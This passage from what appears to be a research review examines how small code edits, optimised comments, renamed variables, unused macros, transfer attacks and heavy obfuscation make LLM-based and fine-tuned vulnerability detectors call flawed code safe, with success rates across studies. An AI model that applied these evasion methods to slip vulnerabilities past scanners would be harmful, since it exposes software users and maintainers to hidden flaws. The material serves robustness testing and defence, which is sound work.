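| Credit for type, location and cause | Right answers for the wrong reason | *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* |
| Paired statistics with a correction for many comparisons | Chance | *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* |
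| Different edits for training and testing | Defences that fit only known edits | Risse and Böhme |

None of these studies combines all the elements. Risse and Böhme tested the same detectors on both harmless edits and repairs, but they used isolated functions. Ding and colleagues later checked a sample of these functions that were labelled vulnerable and judged only 36% of the labels correct. Sun and colleagues used several kinds of edit and checked that the results compile, but they had no repaired versions for comparison.

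Cost used to be a good reason to leave out evidence from running the code, the most expensive element. Zhang and Chen put the cost of their whole audit at about $60,000, or less than two dollars per function, and they have released the inputs that trigger the confirmed flaws. A tester could edit the code, replay the matching input to confirm that the flaw is still there, and then run the detector.

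## Do small edits that leave the program unchanged alter the verdict?

Simple edits do alter verdicts, even when researchers pick them from a fixed list or at random, without looking at how the detector responds. The size of the effect varies widely. Swapping the two branches of an `if` statement lowered the performance of one group of detectors by 15.8% on average, while splitting a compound condition in two lowered it by only 1.3%. According to Risse and Böhme, the most common of these edits are renaming variables and functions, adding statements that never run, replacing statements with equivalent ones, reordering unrelated statements and deleting comments. Programmers make many of the same changes when they tidy up code or copy it from another project, so a detector that can't handle them will also miss flaws that nobody meant to hide.

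### Equivalent conditions and loops

Li, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, evaluated 18 pretrained models, from classifiers with 125 million parameters to GPT-5 mini. To test robustness they took 23,144 functions from PrimeVul, 694 of them vulnerable, and rewrote them in four ways. The code in this table is only an illustration:

| Edit | Before | After | Average loss of performance |
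|---|---|---|---|
| Branch negation | `if (ok) save(); else stop();` | `if (!ok) stop(); else save();` | 15.8% |
| Operator reversal | `a < b` | `b > a` | in between |
| Loop conversion | a `for` loop | an equivalent `while` loop | in between |
| Branch expansion | `if (a && b) save();` | `if (a) { if (b) save(); }` | 1.3% |

If an edit could apply in several places in a function, they changed one place at a time and kept each result as a separate variant. This produced 48,182 variants.

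These losses are drops in balanced accuracy, the study's main measure, which averages recall and the share of safe functions that the detector correctly clears. A detector can lose balanced accuracy by missing more vulnerabilities, raising more false alarms, or both. The losses are therefore not attack success rates, and we can't tell from the 15.8% how many vulnerabilities an attacker could hide by swapping branches.

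Functions with many branches also make up more of the edited set than of the original one, because each suitable condition in a function produces one variant. These functions may be harder to judge even before editing, but this probably isn't the main reason for the losses. UniXcoder, a small classifier pretrained on code, lost only 0.1% on average on the same variants.

Even these textbook edits can change what a program does. In C, `continue` skips the rest of the current pass through a loop. A `for` loop still updates its counter afterwards, but a carelessly converted `while` loop may skip the update and run forever. Hort and colleagues found that such mistakes are common in published edits, so some of the changed verdicts may be correct.

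### Removing names and line breaks

Li and colleagues also replaced variables, parameters and strings with neutral labels such as `VAR0`, as a company might do to keep its code private. Balanced accuracy fell by only 1% on average. They conclude that the models' predictions don't depend solely on the wording of the code.

However, the small average change combines two larger ones that partly cancelled out. After the relabelling, the detectors raised fewer false alarms but missed more vulnerabilities. Before any edits, the five smallest models had an average recall of 75.3% and correctly cleared 73.5% of safe functions, for a balanced accuracy of 74.4%. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that the relabelling had lowered recall to 68.3% and raised the share of safe functions cleared to 78.5%. Balanced accuracy would have dropped by only one point, to 73.4%, but the detectors would have missed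 seven more vulnerabilities in every hundred, and missed vulnerabilities are the only errors an attacker cares about.

Replacing strings isn't always harmless either. Copying a string into a ten-byte array is safe only if the string is short enough, and a label such as `STRING0` hides its length. Some of the extra misses may therefore be reasonable, because the code no longer contains evidence of the flaw.

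As a baseline for their tuned attacks, Sun and colleagues randomly renamed variables in functions that a model had correctly flagged. Between 7% and 30% of the verdicts flipped to "safe", depending on the model. In a similar baseline, adding a comment made of random tokens (words or pieces of words) flipped 13.2% of verdicts. These rates are far below those of tuned edits, but they are high for edits that don't change the program's behavior and weren't designed to mislead. They don't necessarily contradict the 1% loss, because an attack success rate doesn't count wrong verdicts that the edits correct.

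Changing the layout of code can also alter the verdict, at least for some classifiers. Developers usually clean up the spacing in their training data, and each has their own rules. Li and colleagues trained each model with its usual rules, then tested it on code cleaned in three ways. Most models did best on code cleaned by the same rules as their training data. PDBERT, which had seen line breaks in training, performed about 6.9% worse when the researchers removed them from the test code.

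A C compiler ignores most line breaks, but removing the one that ends a `//` comment makes the code on the next line part of the comment. A line break also ends each instruction to the preprocessor, the program that prepares C code for compilation. Part of PDBERT's loss could therefore come from functions whose meaning the edit changed. Still, the result matters to anyone who deploys a fine-tuned classifier, because a mismatch in formatting between training and use can reduce accuracy even without an attacker.

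### Names that mislead

A misleading name gives the model a false clue, rather than only removing a clue as a neutral label does. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah et al., 2024) tested both misleading names and misleading library calls. Its dataset was small, with 228 samples covering eight CWE types and code from four projects, and the models it tested are now several generations old. The paper's lasting contribution is its set of edits, which later researchers have reused.

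Wu and colleagues adapted six of these edits and applied them to functions from BigVul. They sampled 100 vulnerable and 100 safe functions in each of C and C++, although some edits were applicable to only part of this sample. They tested six LLMs released in 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-235B. For comparison, they fine-tuned UniXcoder on BigVul's training data.

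| Edit | Effect on the verdicts |
|---|---|
| Variable names associated with vulnerabilities | Little or none |
| Function names that contradict the label, in either direction (two edits) | Misled both the LLMs and UniXcoder |
| Risky library functions, added but used safely | Pushed Qwen3, Claude and Gemini towards "vulnerable" and the others towards "safe" |
| Safety functions, added in a way that leaves the flaw in place | Misled both the LLMs and UniXcoder, on only 22 functions in C |
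| Risky functions disguised under the names of safer ones | Little or none |

Function names thus had more influence than variable names. This fits the small effect of neutral labels, since Li and colleagues listed variables, parameters and strings among the items they relabelled, but not function names. A function's name often describes its purpose, and a reader who trusts it may check the body less closely.

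Wu and colleagues ranked the models by their average relative change in accuracy across the edits. GPT-4o lost the least, 4.4%, followed by UniXcoder with 6.1%. o3, Qwen3 and Claude each lost between 13% and 15%, Llama 4 lost 18.7%, and Gemini lost 19.1%.

GPT-4o's first place is less impressive than it looks. On C++ functions, its accuracy rose by an average of 6.7% under four of the edits, which Wu and colleagues attribute mainly to its low starting accuracy on one set of functions. Relative changes exaggerate gains from a low base. If accuracy rises from 20% to 30% under one edit and falls from 90% to 60% under another, the relative changes are +50% and −33%. Their average is a gain of about 8%, even though the detector gained 10 percentage points and lost 30.

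The ranking shows that a model can do well on clean code without being robust. Gemini had the highest F1 score on clean code of the six LLMs but was the least robust of all seven models. UniXcoder had the highest F1 score overall and came second in robustness. The experiment can't show that accuracy on clean code and robustness are unrelated in general, because it included only seven models and the six LLMs had nearly the same F1 scores, from 0.61 to 0.66. Changing the prompt alone moved Llama 4's score from 0.51 to 0.62, about twice the gap between the best and worst LLM.

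UniXcoder was trained on BigVul and, like LineVul, may have reached its clean F1 score of about 0.85 partly by reproducing that dataset's many wrong labels. The LLMs, which had no such training, scored close to the 0.67 that a detector would get by flagging everything. Some of the verdicts that the edits changed were therefore probably little better than guesses to begin with.

### Why UniXcoder looks both robust and fragile

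UniXcoder hardly changed in one experiment and came second in another, but it collapsed in a third. In *Generalization-Enhanced Code Vulnerability Detection via Multi-Task Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Du, Wen and colleagues (2024) compared their detector, VulLLM, mainly with UniXcoder. They trained UniXcoder on two datasets, DiverseVul and Devign, and then attacked it in three ways.

| Study | Test data | Edit | Result for UniXcoder |
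|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | PrimeVul | Equivalent conditions and loops | Performance down 0.1% |
| Wu and colleagues | BigVul | Misleading names and added calls | Accuracy down 6.1% |
| Du and colleagues | DiverseVul | Unused code inserted at random | F1 down from 67.3% to 37.8% |
| Du and colleagues | DiverseVul | Renaming guided by the model's output, first method | F1 down from 67.3% to 25.0% |
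| Du and colleagues | DiverseVul | Renaming guided by the model's output, second method | F1 down from 67.3% to 4.4% |

Much of the contradiction comes from how each group chose its edits. Li and colleagues averaged over variants they had made without consulting the detector. Both renaming attacks used the detector's output to decide which changes to make, which makes them far more powerful even if each change is mild. Suppose a random new name flips only 2% of a detector's correct verdicts, so the detector is stable under random renaming. An attacker who can test 50 names on each function, each with an independent 2% chance of working, will still succeed on 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64% of functions.

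Searching can't explain the whole difference, because Du and colleagues inserted the unused code at random and F1 still fell by almost half. A fall in F1 need not mean more missed vulnerabilities, but here it does. With equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, and FPR standing for the false-alarm rate,

F1 = 2 × recall / (1 + recall + FPR).

Since FPR lies between 0 and 1, an F1 of 67.3% requires a recall of at least 51%, while an F1 of 37.8% requires a recall of at most 47%. The detector therefore missed more vulnerabilities after the edit, with recall falling by at least four percentage points and probably by many more. After the stronger renaming attack, recall was below 5%.

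The other likely explanation is the kind of edit. Rearranging a condition keeps nearly all of the original words, while inserting unused code adds new ones. UniXcoder seems to tolerate rearrangement better than added text. Harmless added library calls also misled it in the experiment by Wu and colleagues. The three studies also used different training data and measures. Nobody has run all of these edits on the same trained copy of UniXcoder, so it is unknown how much each difference contributes.

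Du and colleagues found that UniXcoder did worse on ReVeal, a dataset it had not trained on, than on DiverseVul, both before and after the attacks. On unmodified ReVeal code, its F1 was 59.6%, almost eight points lower than on DiverseVul. It fell to 31.9% after the random insertions and to 20.5% and 2.2% under the two renaming attacks.

In a 2026 test of ten detectors with four different designs, inserting unused code improved performance on Devign and reduced it on BigVul. A robustness result from one dataset may therefore be reversed on another. This could be because the added code makes a function more like the vulnerable or the safe examples in a particular dataset, for instance by making it longer, but the results don't establish that length was the cause.

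### Why the verdicts change

If a detector always gives the same answer to the same input, and changing only a function's name changes the verdict, then the name caused the new verdict. Researchers have shown in this way that names, layout and unused code influence detectors. It is harder to find out why a model gives these features so much weight, or whether it also recognises the flaw.

One possible explanation is that edited code looks odd and the detector has never seen anything like it. Risse and Böhme checked this for their 11 edits. They measured how natural the code looked using cross-entropy, which is low when a language model finds each token easy to predict from the ones before it. For code with tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, the cross-entropy is

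*H* = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁).

Their edits did not make the code less natural by this measure, so unnatural code is unlikely to explain the losses in their experiment. It could still explain some of the verdicts that Sun and colleagues flipped with random names, which no programmer would choose.

A more likely cause is that detectors learn shortcuts from their training data. The strongest evidence is that Risse and Böhme's extra training helped only against the edits it covered. A detector that had learned to rely on the program's behaviour rather than its wording should have improved on other edits too.

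Risse and colleagues built a classifier that scored highly using only word counts, which also suggests that detectors may rely on surface clues. Its success shows that the datasets contain enough of these clues for a high score, but not that the leading detectors used them, since two systems can reach similar scores in different ways.

A detector's input also limits what it can learn. In the test of ten detectors, models given the words of the code did worse after renaming, while the performance of those given only its structure hardly changed. This is almost guaranteed, because names that aren't in the input can't affect the output. But it confirms that the weakness comes from how the code is represented and isn't common to all learned detectors.

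Length limits can remove the flaw from the input. Many small classifiers read only the first 512 tokens. Li and colleagues examined 5,480 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions in PrimeVul, and in 1,473 of them (27%), the two versions were identical up to the cutoff. Training on such a pair gives the classifier the same text labeled both "vulnerable" and "safe", which can only add noise. When the researchers cut the functions down to the lines most likely to matter, performance improved by 4% on average. This shows that truncation hurts detection. It may also encourage shortcuts, but the researchers didn't test that.

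Li and colleagues suggest that, among edits that keep the code equivalent, branch negation harms detection most because it moves whole blocks of code, which puts unrelated lines between the place where a value is set and the place where it is used. Branch expansion might do little harm because it splits the logic into smaller steps. They attribute UniXcoder's stability to contrastive learning, which trains a model to give matching inputs similar internal representations.

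These explanations are plausible, but they remain hypotheses. Researchers could test the last one by training two copies of UniXcoder, one with contrastive learning and one without, and giving both the same edited functions. Even if that explanation is right for rearranged conditions, Du and colleagues' results show that contrastive learning did not make UniXcoder robust to edits in general.

Perhaps the clearest sign that detectors use text with no effect on the program comes from code that nobody had attacked. Sun and colleagues built a defensive filter that removes comments and preprocessor lines before a model reads the code. They also tested it on unattacked functions, where the comments were the original programmers' own. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, correctly flagged 1,552 of the 5,000 vulnerable functions without the filter and 1,685 with it, an increase in recall from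 31.0% to 33.7%.

Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the model relies on text that never runs. The change in verdicts shows that the removed text had an influence, but there are several possible explanations. Comments describing what the programmer intended may lead the model to classify flawed code as safe. The flaw may be easier to find in shorter code. Preprocessor lines, which appeared in 12.8% of the functions, can control which parts of the code the compiler includes, so removing them may change what the program seems to do. The model may also have become more likely to flag any function, safe or vulnerable, which could be tested by running the same filter on safe functions.

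## How much worse are edits chosen to defeat the detector?

An attacker who chooses an edit for its effect on the detector can hide far more vulnerabilities than one who edits at random. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, a comment of random tokens flipped 13.2% of a model's correct detections. A comment of the same length, optimised to make the model answer "safe", flipped 91.5%. The gap can be narrower, and it sometimes disappears when the edit renames variables.

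### Four ways to choose an edit

For random edits, the tester picks a new name or piece of text by chance, without considering the detector, and counts how often the verdict changes.

An attacker who can query the detector submits edited versions of a function and keeps the changes that help. This is easier if the detector returns a confidence score, because a fall from 0.95 to 0.80 shows that a change helped even though the verdict is still "vulnerable". If the detector returns only a verdict, the attacker can't tell whether a change helped until the verdict flips.

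An attacker with the model's weights can use its gradients to narrow a huge number of possible edits to a few promising ones.

The last option is a transfer attack, in which the attacker chooses the edits using a different model, called a surrogate. The attack needs no practice queries to the target, so the target's owner has no suspicious series of submissions to notice.

### Six models and five kinds of edit

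Sun and colleagues tested six models on 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions. For each of five kinds of edit, they optimised one piece of text using the gradients of a surrogate model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, then inserted it into every function that the tested model had correctly flagged. For three models with public weights, they also repeated the optimisation on the tested model itself. The table gives each model's complete resistance to the five edits.

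| Model | Recall on clean code | False-alarm rate | Complete resistance, text from the surrogate | Complete resistance, text from the target itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0% | 16.8% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| CodeAstra | 69.1% | 70.0% | 5.0% | 0.1% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 99.0% | not reported | 12.3% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.4% | 11.0% | 0.6% | not tested on all five |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 36.2% | 13.0% | weights not public |
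| GPT-5-mini | 73.6% | 54.4% | 56.0% | weights not public |

Five of the six models kept 13% or less of their detections. CodeAstra did worst. Of the 3,454 vulnerable functions it had flagged, only four stayed flagged under every edit optimised on CodeAstra itself.

GPT-5-mini kept 55.96%, more than four times as much as the next best model. Among the five models with a known false-alarm rate, it was also the best at telling vulnerable code from safe code, but its recall exceeded its false-alarm rate by only 19 percentage points. For GPT-4o the difference was 10 points. StarCoder2 flagged 99.0% of the vulnerable functions, but it may flag nearly all safe functions too.

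The next table gives the success rate of each kind of edit when it uses text from the surrogate. Two of the edits involve the C preprocessor. One adds a block that it discards, and the other adds a macro (a named shorthand) that the program never uses.

| Model | Renamed variable | Comment | Discarded block | Unused macro | Unreachable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7% | 64.5% | 99.0% | 96.3% | 59.8% |
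| CodeAstra | 4.7% | 78.6% | 42.6% | 75.5% | 72.1% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 1.3% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 86.8% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 26.9% | 91.5% | 98.8% | 85.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4o | 31.1% | 65.5% | 71.6% | 42.4% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 10.6% | 18.3% | 28.1% | 21.6% | 17.6% |

A robustness score can depend heavily on which edits are tested. StarCoder2's complete resistance was 12.3%, but without the unused macro it would have been at least 92.9%, because the success rates of the other four edits add up to only 7.1%. A tester who left out that one edit would have ranked StarCoder2 as the most robust of the six.

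The success rates are only roughly comparable between models. All six were tested on the same text, but each rate covers only the functions that model had detected, about 1,100 for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and almost 5,000 for StarCoder2. The surrogate also belongs to the same family as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which may have made that model easier to attack.

### What random edits miss

Optimised comments defeated 91.5% of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's detections, while random comments defeated about 13%. Testing with random comments alone would therefore have overstated the model's robustness to this kind of edit.

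The two tests measure different things. For a function *x* and an edit *e*, let *F*(*x*, *e*) be 1 if the edit flips the verdict and 0 if it doesn't. A random test estimates the average of *F* over functions and edits. Sun and colleagues searched for the one text that works best across all functions. An attacker with more time could search for the best text for each function separately. These three quantities always come in the same order:

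average over *x* and *e* of *F* ≤ max over *e* of (average over *x* of *F*) ≤ average over *x* of (max over *e* of *F*)

The random test's 13.2% estimates the first quantity. The 91.5% is a lower bound on the second, and therefore on the third. If the texts that fool a detector are rare, random sampling will seldom hit one, and the detector will look robust even though an optimiser can easily find one. Random edits are a reasonable way to estimate how a detector handles harmless variation in style, but a poor way to estimate how it will perform when someone is trying to get past it.

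*ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) found a similar gap on four other detectors. A fixed comment flipped 3% to 17% of verdicts and comments adapted to the detector flipped 91% to 100%, though the adaptive attacker also had many more attempts.

For renamed variables, the gap between optimised and random names depends on which model the attacker optimised against. Names optimised on CodeAstra itself flipped 85.4% of its detections. Names optimised on the surrogate flipped 4.7% of CodeAstra's detections and 1.3% of StarCoder2's, less than the lowest rate for random names on any model (7%).

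### When an edit carries over to another model

Edits can transfer between models that aren't closely related. With one kind of edit, text that Sun and colleagues prepared on a Qwen model flipped 99.0% of Llama 3.1 8B's detections and 71.6% of GPT-4o's. Keeping a model's weights secret is therefore weak protection against some edits.

Denying attackers access to the target model protects better against renaming. Names prepared on Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters flipped 6.9% and 6.4% of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's detections, about what random names might achieve. Names prepared on the 14-billion-parameter model flipped 26.9%, and names optimised on the target itself flipped 92.6%. Optimising on the target took about 20 hours on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor that can be rented by the hour, so the cost would not stop a determined attacker.

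Access to the target's weights did not always help. Three models were attacked both with text optimised on the model itself and with text transferred from another model, which allows 15 comparisons, one for each model and kind of edit. Text optimised on the target did better in nine, worse in five and equally well in one. On Llama 3.1 8B, comments optimised on the model itself had a success rate of 42.0%, compared with 64.5% for transferred comments. A test that uses only the target's own gradients can miss attacks that a transfer test would find, so a careful tester would run both.

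GPT-5-mini's high resistance might mean only that the surrogate was too weak or too different from it. To check, Sun and colleagues optimised names on the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and tried them on GPT-5-mini. The success rate rose only from 10.6% to 13.4%. This is some evidence that GPT-5-mini is harder to fool, but the test covered only renaming, and the stronger surrogate came from the same family as the first. They also did not search for edits by querying GPT-5-mini itself. Its 56% therefore measures resistance to edits optimised on other models, and may overstate its resistance to an attacker who uses its answers to choose edits.

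Li and Tang (2025), in *A Small Leak Sinks All*, studied whether edits that fool small, older code models also fool LLMs for code. Their method reached success rates of up to 64% without feedback from the target model. This figure is a maximum and covers code classification in general, so we can't treat it as a result on vulnerability detection. Edits transferred even though the models disagreed about which parts of the code mattered most, so two models may share a weakness even if they attend to different parts.

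### How far these results reach

The optimised text often looks unnatural. Sun and colleagues note that a style checker or a project's naming rules might reject it, and a person reading the change might question the gibberish. Their success rates don't account for either possibility. An attacker could restrict the search to plausible names, which would probably lower the success rate, but Sun and colleagues did not measure by how much.

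The detectors received one function at a time, with at most 4,096 tokens of code. Longer functions were slightly harder to flip. The correlation between a function's length and the number of edits that worked on it ranged from −0.02 to −0.17, depending on the model. A detector that reads several files might resist the edits better if a fixed piece of text has less influence when there is more code around it, but the correlations are too small to support much of a prediction, and a longer function is very different from a function shown with its callers.

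Nearly all the results also come from one prompt, which asked for a verdict in a fixed format. When the model was given a much shorter question, text optimised for the original prompt still flipped 97.2% of detections when placed in comments and 99.7% when placed in discarded preprocessor blocks, so the effect does not depend on the exact wording of the question. But neither prompt resembles the instructions of a commercial scanner, which may tell the model to trace data or verify its findings.

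The success rate also depends on which functions are used in the optimisation. Sun and colleagues repeated the renaming attack three times on each of three models, using a different sample of functions each time. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate averaged 31.1% with a standard deviation of 11.3 points, compared with 43.5% in the main result for the same attack. Most other figures come from a single run. A ten-point difference between two models could easily be due to the choice of sample, but that can't explain the difference between GPT-5-mini's 56% and Llama's 0.3%.

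High false-alarm rates also weaken the results, especially for CodeAstra, whose verdicts were close to arbitrary before any edit. The results for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B are more informative, because both flagged vulnerable functions about twice as often as safe ones and still lost almost all of their correct detections after the edits. The tests also left out static analysis, which might have caught some of the hidden flaws.

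### Attacks that learn from the detector's answers

Attacks on learned detectors predate LLM-based ones. In *EaTVul*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024) reported success rates of up to 100% against earlier deep-learning detectors. Most work since then has assumed that the attacker can query the target but not see its weights.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *HogVul*, combined renaming with changes to a function's structure, using the detector's confidence to guide the search. They compared HogVul with two earlier attacks, ALERT, which only renames variables, and DIP, which only inserts code that never runs. The targets were three small fine-tuned classifiers, CodeT5, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, on three datasets. Averaged over the nine pairs of classifier and dataset, HogVul succeeded 87.5% of the time, ALERT 61.1% and DIP 62.2%.

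| Detector | Dataset | ALERT | DIP | HogVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | Devign | 81.5% | 53.1% | 97.3% |
| CodeT5 | DiverseVul | 60.0% | 74.5% | 96.5% |
| CodeT5 | BigVul | 48.1% | 72.3% | 84.8% |
| CodeBERT | Devign | 78.4% | 59.8% | 89.7% |
| CodeBERT | DiverseVul | 44.9% | 67.7% | 80.6% |
| CodeBERT | BigVul | 56.0% | 67.7% | 75.3% |
| GraphCodeBERT | Devign | 79.0% | 49.5% | 91.6% |
| GraphCodeBERT | DiverseVul | 46.2% | 59.6% | 81.7% |
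| GraphCodeBERT | BigVul | 56.1% | 56.0% | 90.0% |

Yang and colleagues report an average gain of 26 percentage points over the two baselines. The gain over the better baseline in each row is about 17 points, which is a fairer estimate of what the combination adds because an attacker limited to one kind of edit would pick the better one. Which kind is better seems to depend more on the data than on the detector. For all three classifiers, renaming did better on Devign and inserted code did better on DiverseVul.

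Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Shield broken*, assumed an attacker who sees only the verdict. Their attack, SVulAttack, uses similarity between pieces of code to estimate which statements matter and how confident the detector is. It flipped 49.0% of verdicts against LineVul, the fine-tuned classifier whose apparent precision nearly halved under Zhang and Chen's corrected labels. They report relative improvements of 150.0% over DIP and 240.3% over CODA, an attack that combines renaming with inserted code. Those gains imply success rates of about 19.6% and 14.4% respectively. They also tested seven other models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 nano and Claude Sonnet 4, but the 49.0% applies only to LineVul.

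Telling an LLM to fool a detector apparently doesn't make its edits more effective. In *AdvCodeGen*, Jung, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rewrite vulnerable functions and tested the results on six fine-tuned models. About a third of the attacks succeeded when they asked only for a rewrite, and slightly fewer (30.2%) when they also told the model to evade vulnerability detectors. Their own system raised the rate to 51.2% by giving the model specific rewriting rules and trying others when the detector still flagged the result.

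Some of those successes may come from edits that changed what the program does. Jung and colleagues checked their rules on 160 small programs with unit tests. All 160 still passed after one edit, but only 149 passed after four successive edits. One of the published rules turns `if (n)` into a `switch` statement that runs the same code only when `n` is 1. In C, `if (n)` runs that code for any nonzero `n`, so the two versions are equivalent only if the condition is always 0 or 1.

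### The same attack with very different results

Success rates from different papers look comparable because they are all percentages, and several papers use the same baselines, models and datasets. For example, Yang et al. and Jung et al. both ran ALERT against the same three classifiers on BigVul and Devign.

| Detector | Dataset | ALERT's success rate in Yang and colleagues | ALERT's success rate in Jung and colleagues |
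|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | BigVul | 48.1% | 2.8% |
| CodeBERT | BigVul | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| GraphCodeBERT | BigVul | 56.1% | 52.1% |
| CodeT5 | Devign | 81.5% | 36.9% |
| CodeBERT | Devign | 78.4% | 22.2% |
| GraphCodeBERT | Devign | 79.0% | 40.0% |

ALERT was 22 times as successful against CodeBERT on BigVul in one paper as in the other. Several differences between the studies could contribute. Jung and colleagues removed test functions that closely resembled others, which left 862 of 2,205 vulnerable samples, and they limited how long ALERT could search. They counted an attack as successful only if it made the detector call vulnerable code safe. Yang and colleagues define the attack's goal as any wrong answer, so they may also have counted cases where the detector flagged safe code. Each group also trained its own copies of the classifiers.

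A detector's training may greatly affect how often an attack succeeds. When Jung and colleagues tested models on BigVul, GraphCodeBERT was by far the easiest for ALERT to fool and the hardest for their own attack, which succeeded only 14.4% of the time. They attribute this to the model's use of data flow, which would make it sensitive to names and less sensitive to structure. But their trained copy had an F1 score of only 42% on BigVul, compared with 92% for CodeBERT, so it may have behaved differently because it had learned the task badly. When Yang and colleagues tested HogVul on BigVul, GraphCodeBERT was the easiest model to fool, and the attack succeeded against it 90.0% of the time.

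Comparisons between attacks are safest when the attacks target the same trained detector, use the same functions and define success the same way. HogVul's lead over ALERT and DIP was measured this way, as was the gap between random and optimised comments. The rates for the six models in the experiment by Sun and colleagues can be compared with some caution, because each covers a different set of detected functions.

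Comparisons across papers are much weaker. We can't conclude from SVulAttack's 49.0% on LineVul that it is a worse attack than HogVul, because HogVul could use confidence scores. Nor can we conclude from GPT-5-mini's 44.0% under transferred text that it is more robust than LineVul, because SVulAttack could learn from LineVul's verdicts. Ranking these attacks would require running all of them on the same detectors with the same access and query limit.

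## What does heavy obfuscation do to detection?

Obfuscation makes a program's code harder to understand without changing what the program does. Companies use it to stop others from copying their software, and malware authors use it to get past scanners. It changes far more of the code than renaming a variable or adding a comment does. In a test of 15 models, obfuscation hid many flaws that the models had found, but it also led them to find flaws they had missed, so the totals changed little. The clearest exception was virtualisation, which hid most of the flaws that the models had found in C and C++.

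### Layout, data flow and control flow

Layout obfuscation changes surface features of the code, such as names, comments, spacing and the choice between equivalent constructs. Several of the small edits already described, including renaming and loop conversion, are forms of layout obfuscation.

Data-flow obfuscation changes how a program represents and stores its values, so familiar numbers, strings and structures no longer appear in their usual form.

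Control-flow obfuscation hides the order in which a program's steps run. Its most extreme form, virtualisation, turns the program's logic into instructions for an invented machine, so most of the readable source code is the interpreter that runs them.

### Nineteen techniques and a four-level score

In *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) applied 19 techniques from these three classes to 565 vulnerable files in C, C++, Python and Solidity, a language for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who rewrote conditions and loops. They mostly applied related techniques together, producing 12 obfuscated versions of each file. They tested 15 models from the Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek and OpenAI families, all well behind the best models of late 2026.

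Each model wrote a report on each file, and the report received a score from 1 to 4:

| Score | What the model reported | Right type found? | Any flaw found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No flaw | No | No |
| 2 | One or more flaws, none of the right type | No | Yes |
| 3 | Only the right type | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | The right type and others | Yes | Yes |

The main results count only scores 3 and 4 as detections. This is stricter than a yes-or-no verdict, but a model can still earn a 4 by listing many vulnerability types, one of which happens to be right. Li and colleagues sometimes say that scores 3 and 4 show the model also located the flaw, although the scale as they define it covers only the type. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the 15 detectors, assigned the scores, including those for its own reports.

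### Flaws hidden and flaws revealed

Li and colleagues call it a downgrade when a model finds the flaw in the original file but misses it in the obfuscated one, and an upgrade when the reverse happens. The table gives both as shares of all cases, where a case is one model reading one obfuscated version of one file. The last two columns convert these shares using the models' average detection rate on the original files.

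| Language | Found in the original files | Found, then missed | Missed, then found | Share of found flaws hidden | Share of missed flaws revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solidity | 58% | 10.7% | 8.1% | about 18% | about 19% |
| C++ | 19% | 9.2% | 6.4% | about 48% | about 8% |
| C | 15% | 8.4% | 7.1% | about 58% | about 8% |
| Python | 17% | 7.5% | 6.7% | about 44% | about 8% |

After obfuscation, the models miss flaws they had found before but find nearly as many that they had missed. In C, they lost more than half of the flaws they had found, yet the detection rate fell by only 1.3 percentage points on average. Total detection rates therefore understate the effect of obfuscation, because finding other flaws doesn't help to catch an attacker whose own flaw is now hidden.

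Solidity had by far the smallest losses of the four languages as a share of the flaws the models had found. Li and colleagues conclude that it is the most sensitive, since it has the highest share of downgrades. But a model can only lose a flaw it has found, and the models found far more flaws in Solidity than in the other languages.

The scoring may explain part of this. The Solidity files contain only nine types of flaw, and every model reported some flaw in at least 94% of the original files. A model that lists several common contract flaws will often include the right one, whatever the code looks like. The C files cover 119 types, so listing several common flaws would include the right one much less often.

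Li and colleagues suggest that obfuscation reveals flaws by removing misleading clues, so the model has to look at what the code does. This explanation is plausible for comments. DeepSeek-V3's detection rate rose from 83% to 88% in Solidity and from 24% to 29% in Python after comments were deleted. Llama 3.1 8B's recall also rose slightly when Sun and colleagues filtered out comments and preprocessor lines.

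Many of the other changes could reflect unstable verdicts. If each model had picked files at random, at its own detection rate, and picked again for every obfuscated version, about 12% of cases in C would have been losses and another 12% gains. The actual figures, 8.4% and 7.1%, are not very far below that. In Solidity, random picking would have given about 22% each way, more than twice the actual figures, so the verdicts there had a steadier basis. The models ran with almost no random variation, so most of the changes probably do come from the altered text, but the models may be responding to features of the text that don't help identify vulnerabilities.

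If the gains were systematic, a detector could exploit them by classifying several versions of the same code. Hort and colleagues tested this with milder edits, the 16 that had passed their manual inspection. They ran two fine-tuned classifiers on the original and edited versions of each function and combined the predictions in three ways, none of which improved accuracy.

### How 80% and 10.7% fit together

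Li and colleagues report an attack success rate of about 80% for virtualisation on C and C++. This rate is not directly comparable with the much lower Solidity figure, where detections were lost in 10.7% of cases, because the two have different denominators.

The 10.7% is 2,475 out of 23,040 cases, which come from testing 15 models on 12 obfuscated versions of each of 128 Solidity files. The total includes mild changes such as deleted comments, as well as every case where the model had already missed the flaw in the original file, so obfuscation could not have caused the miss.

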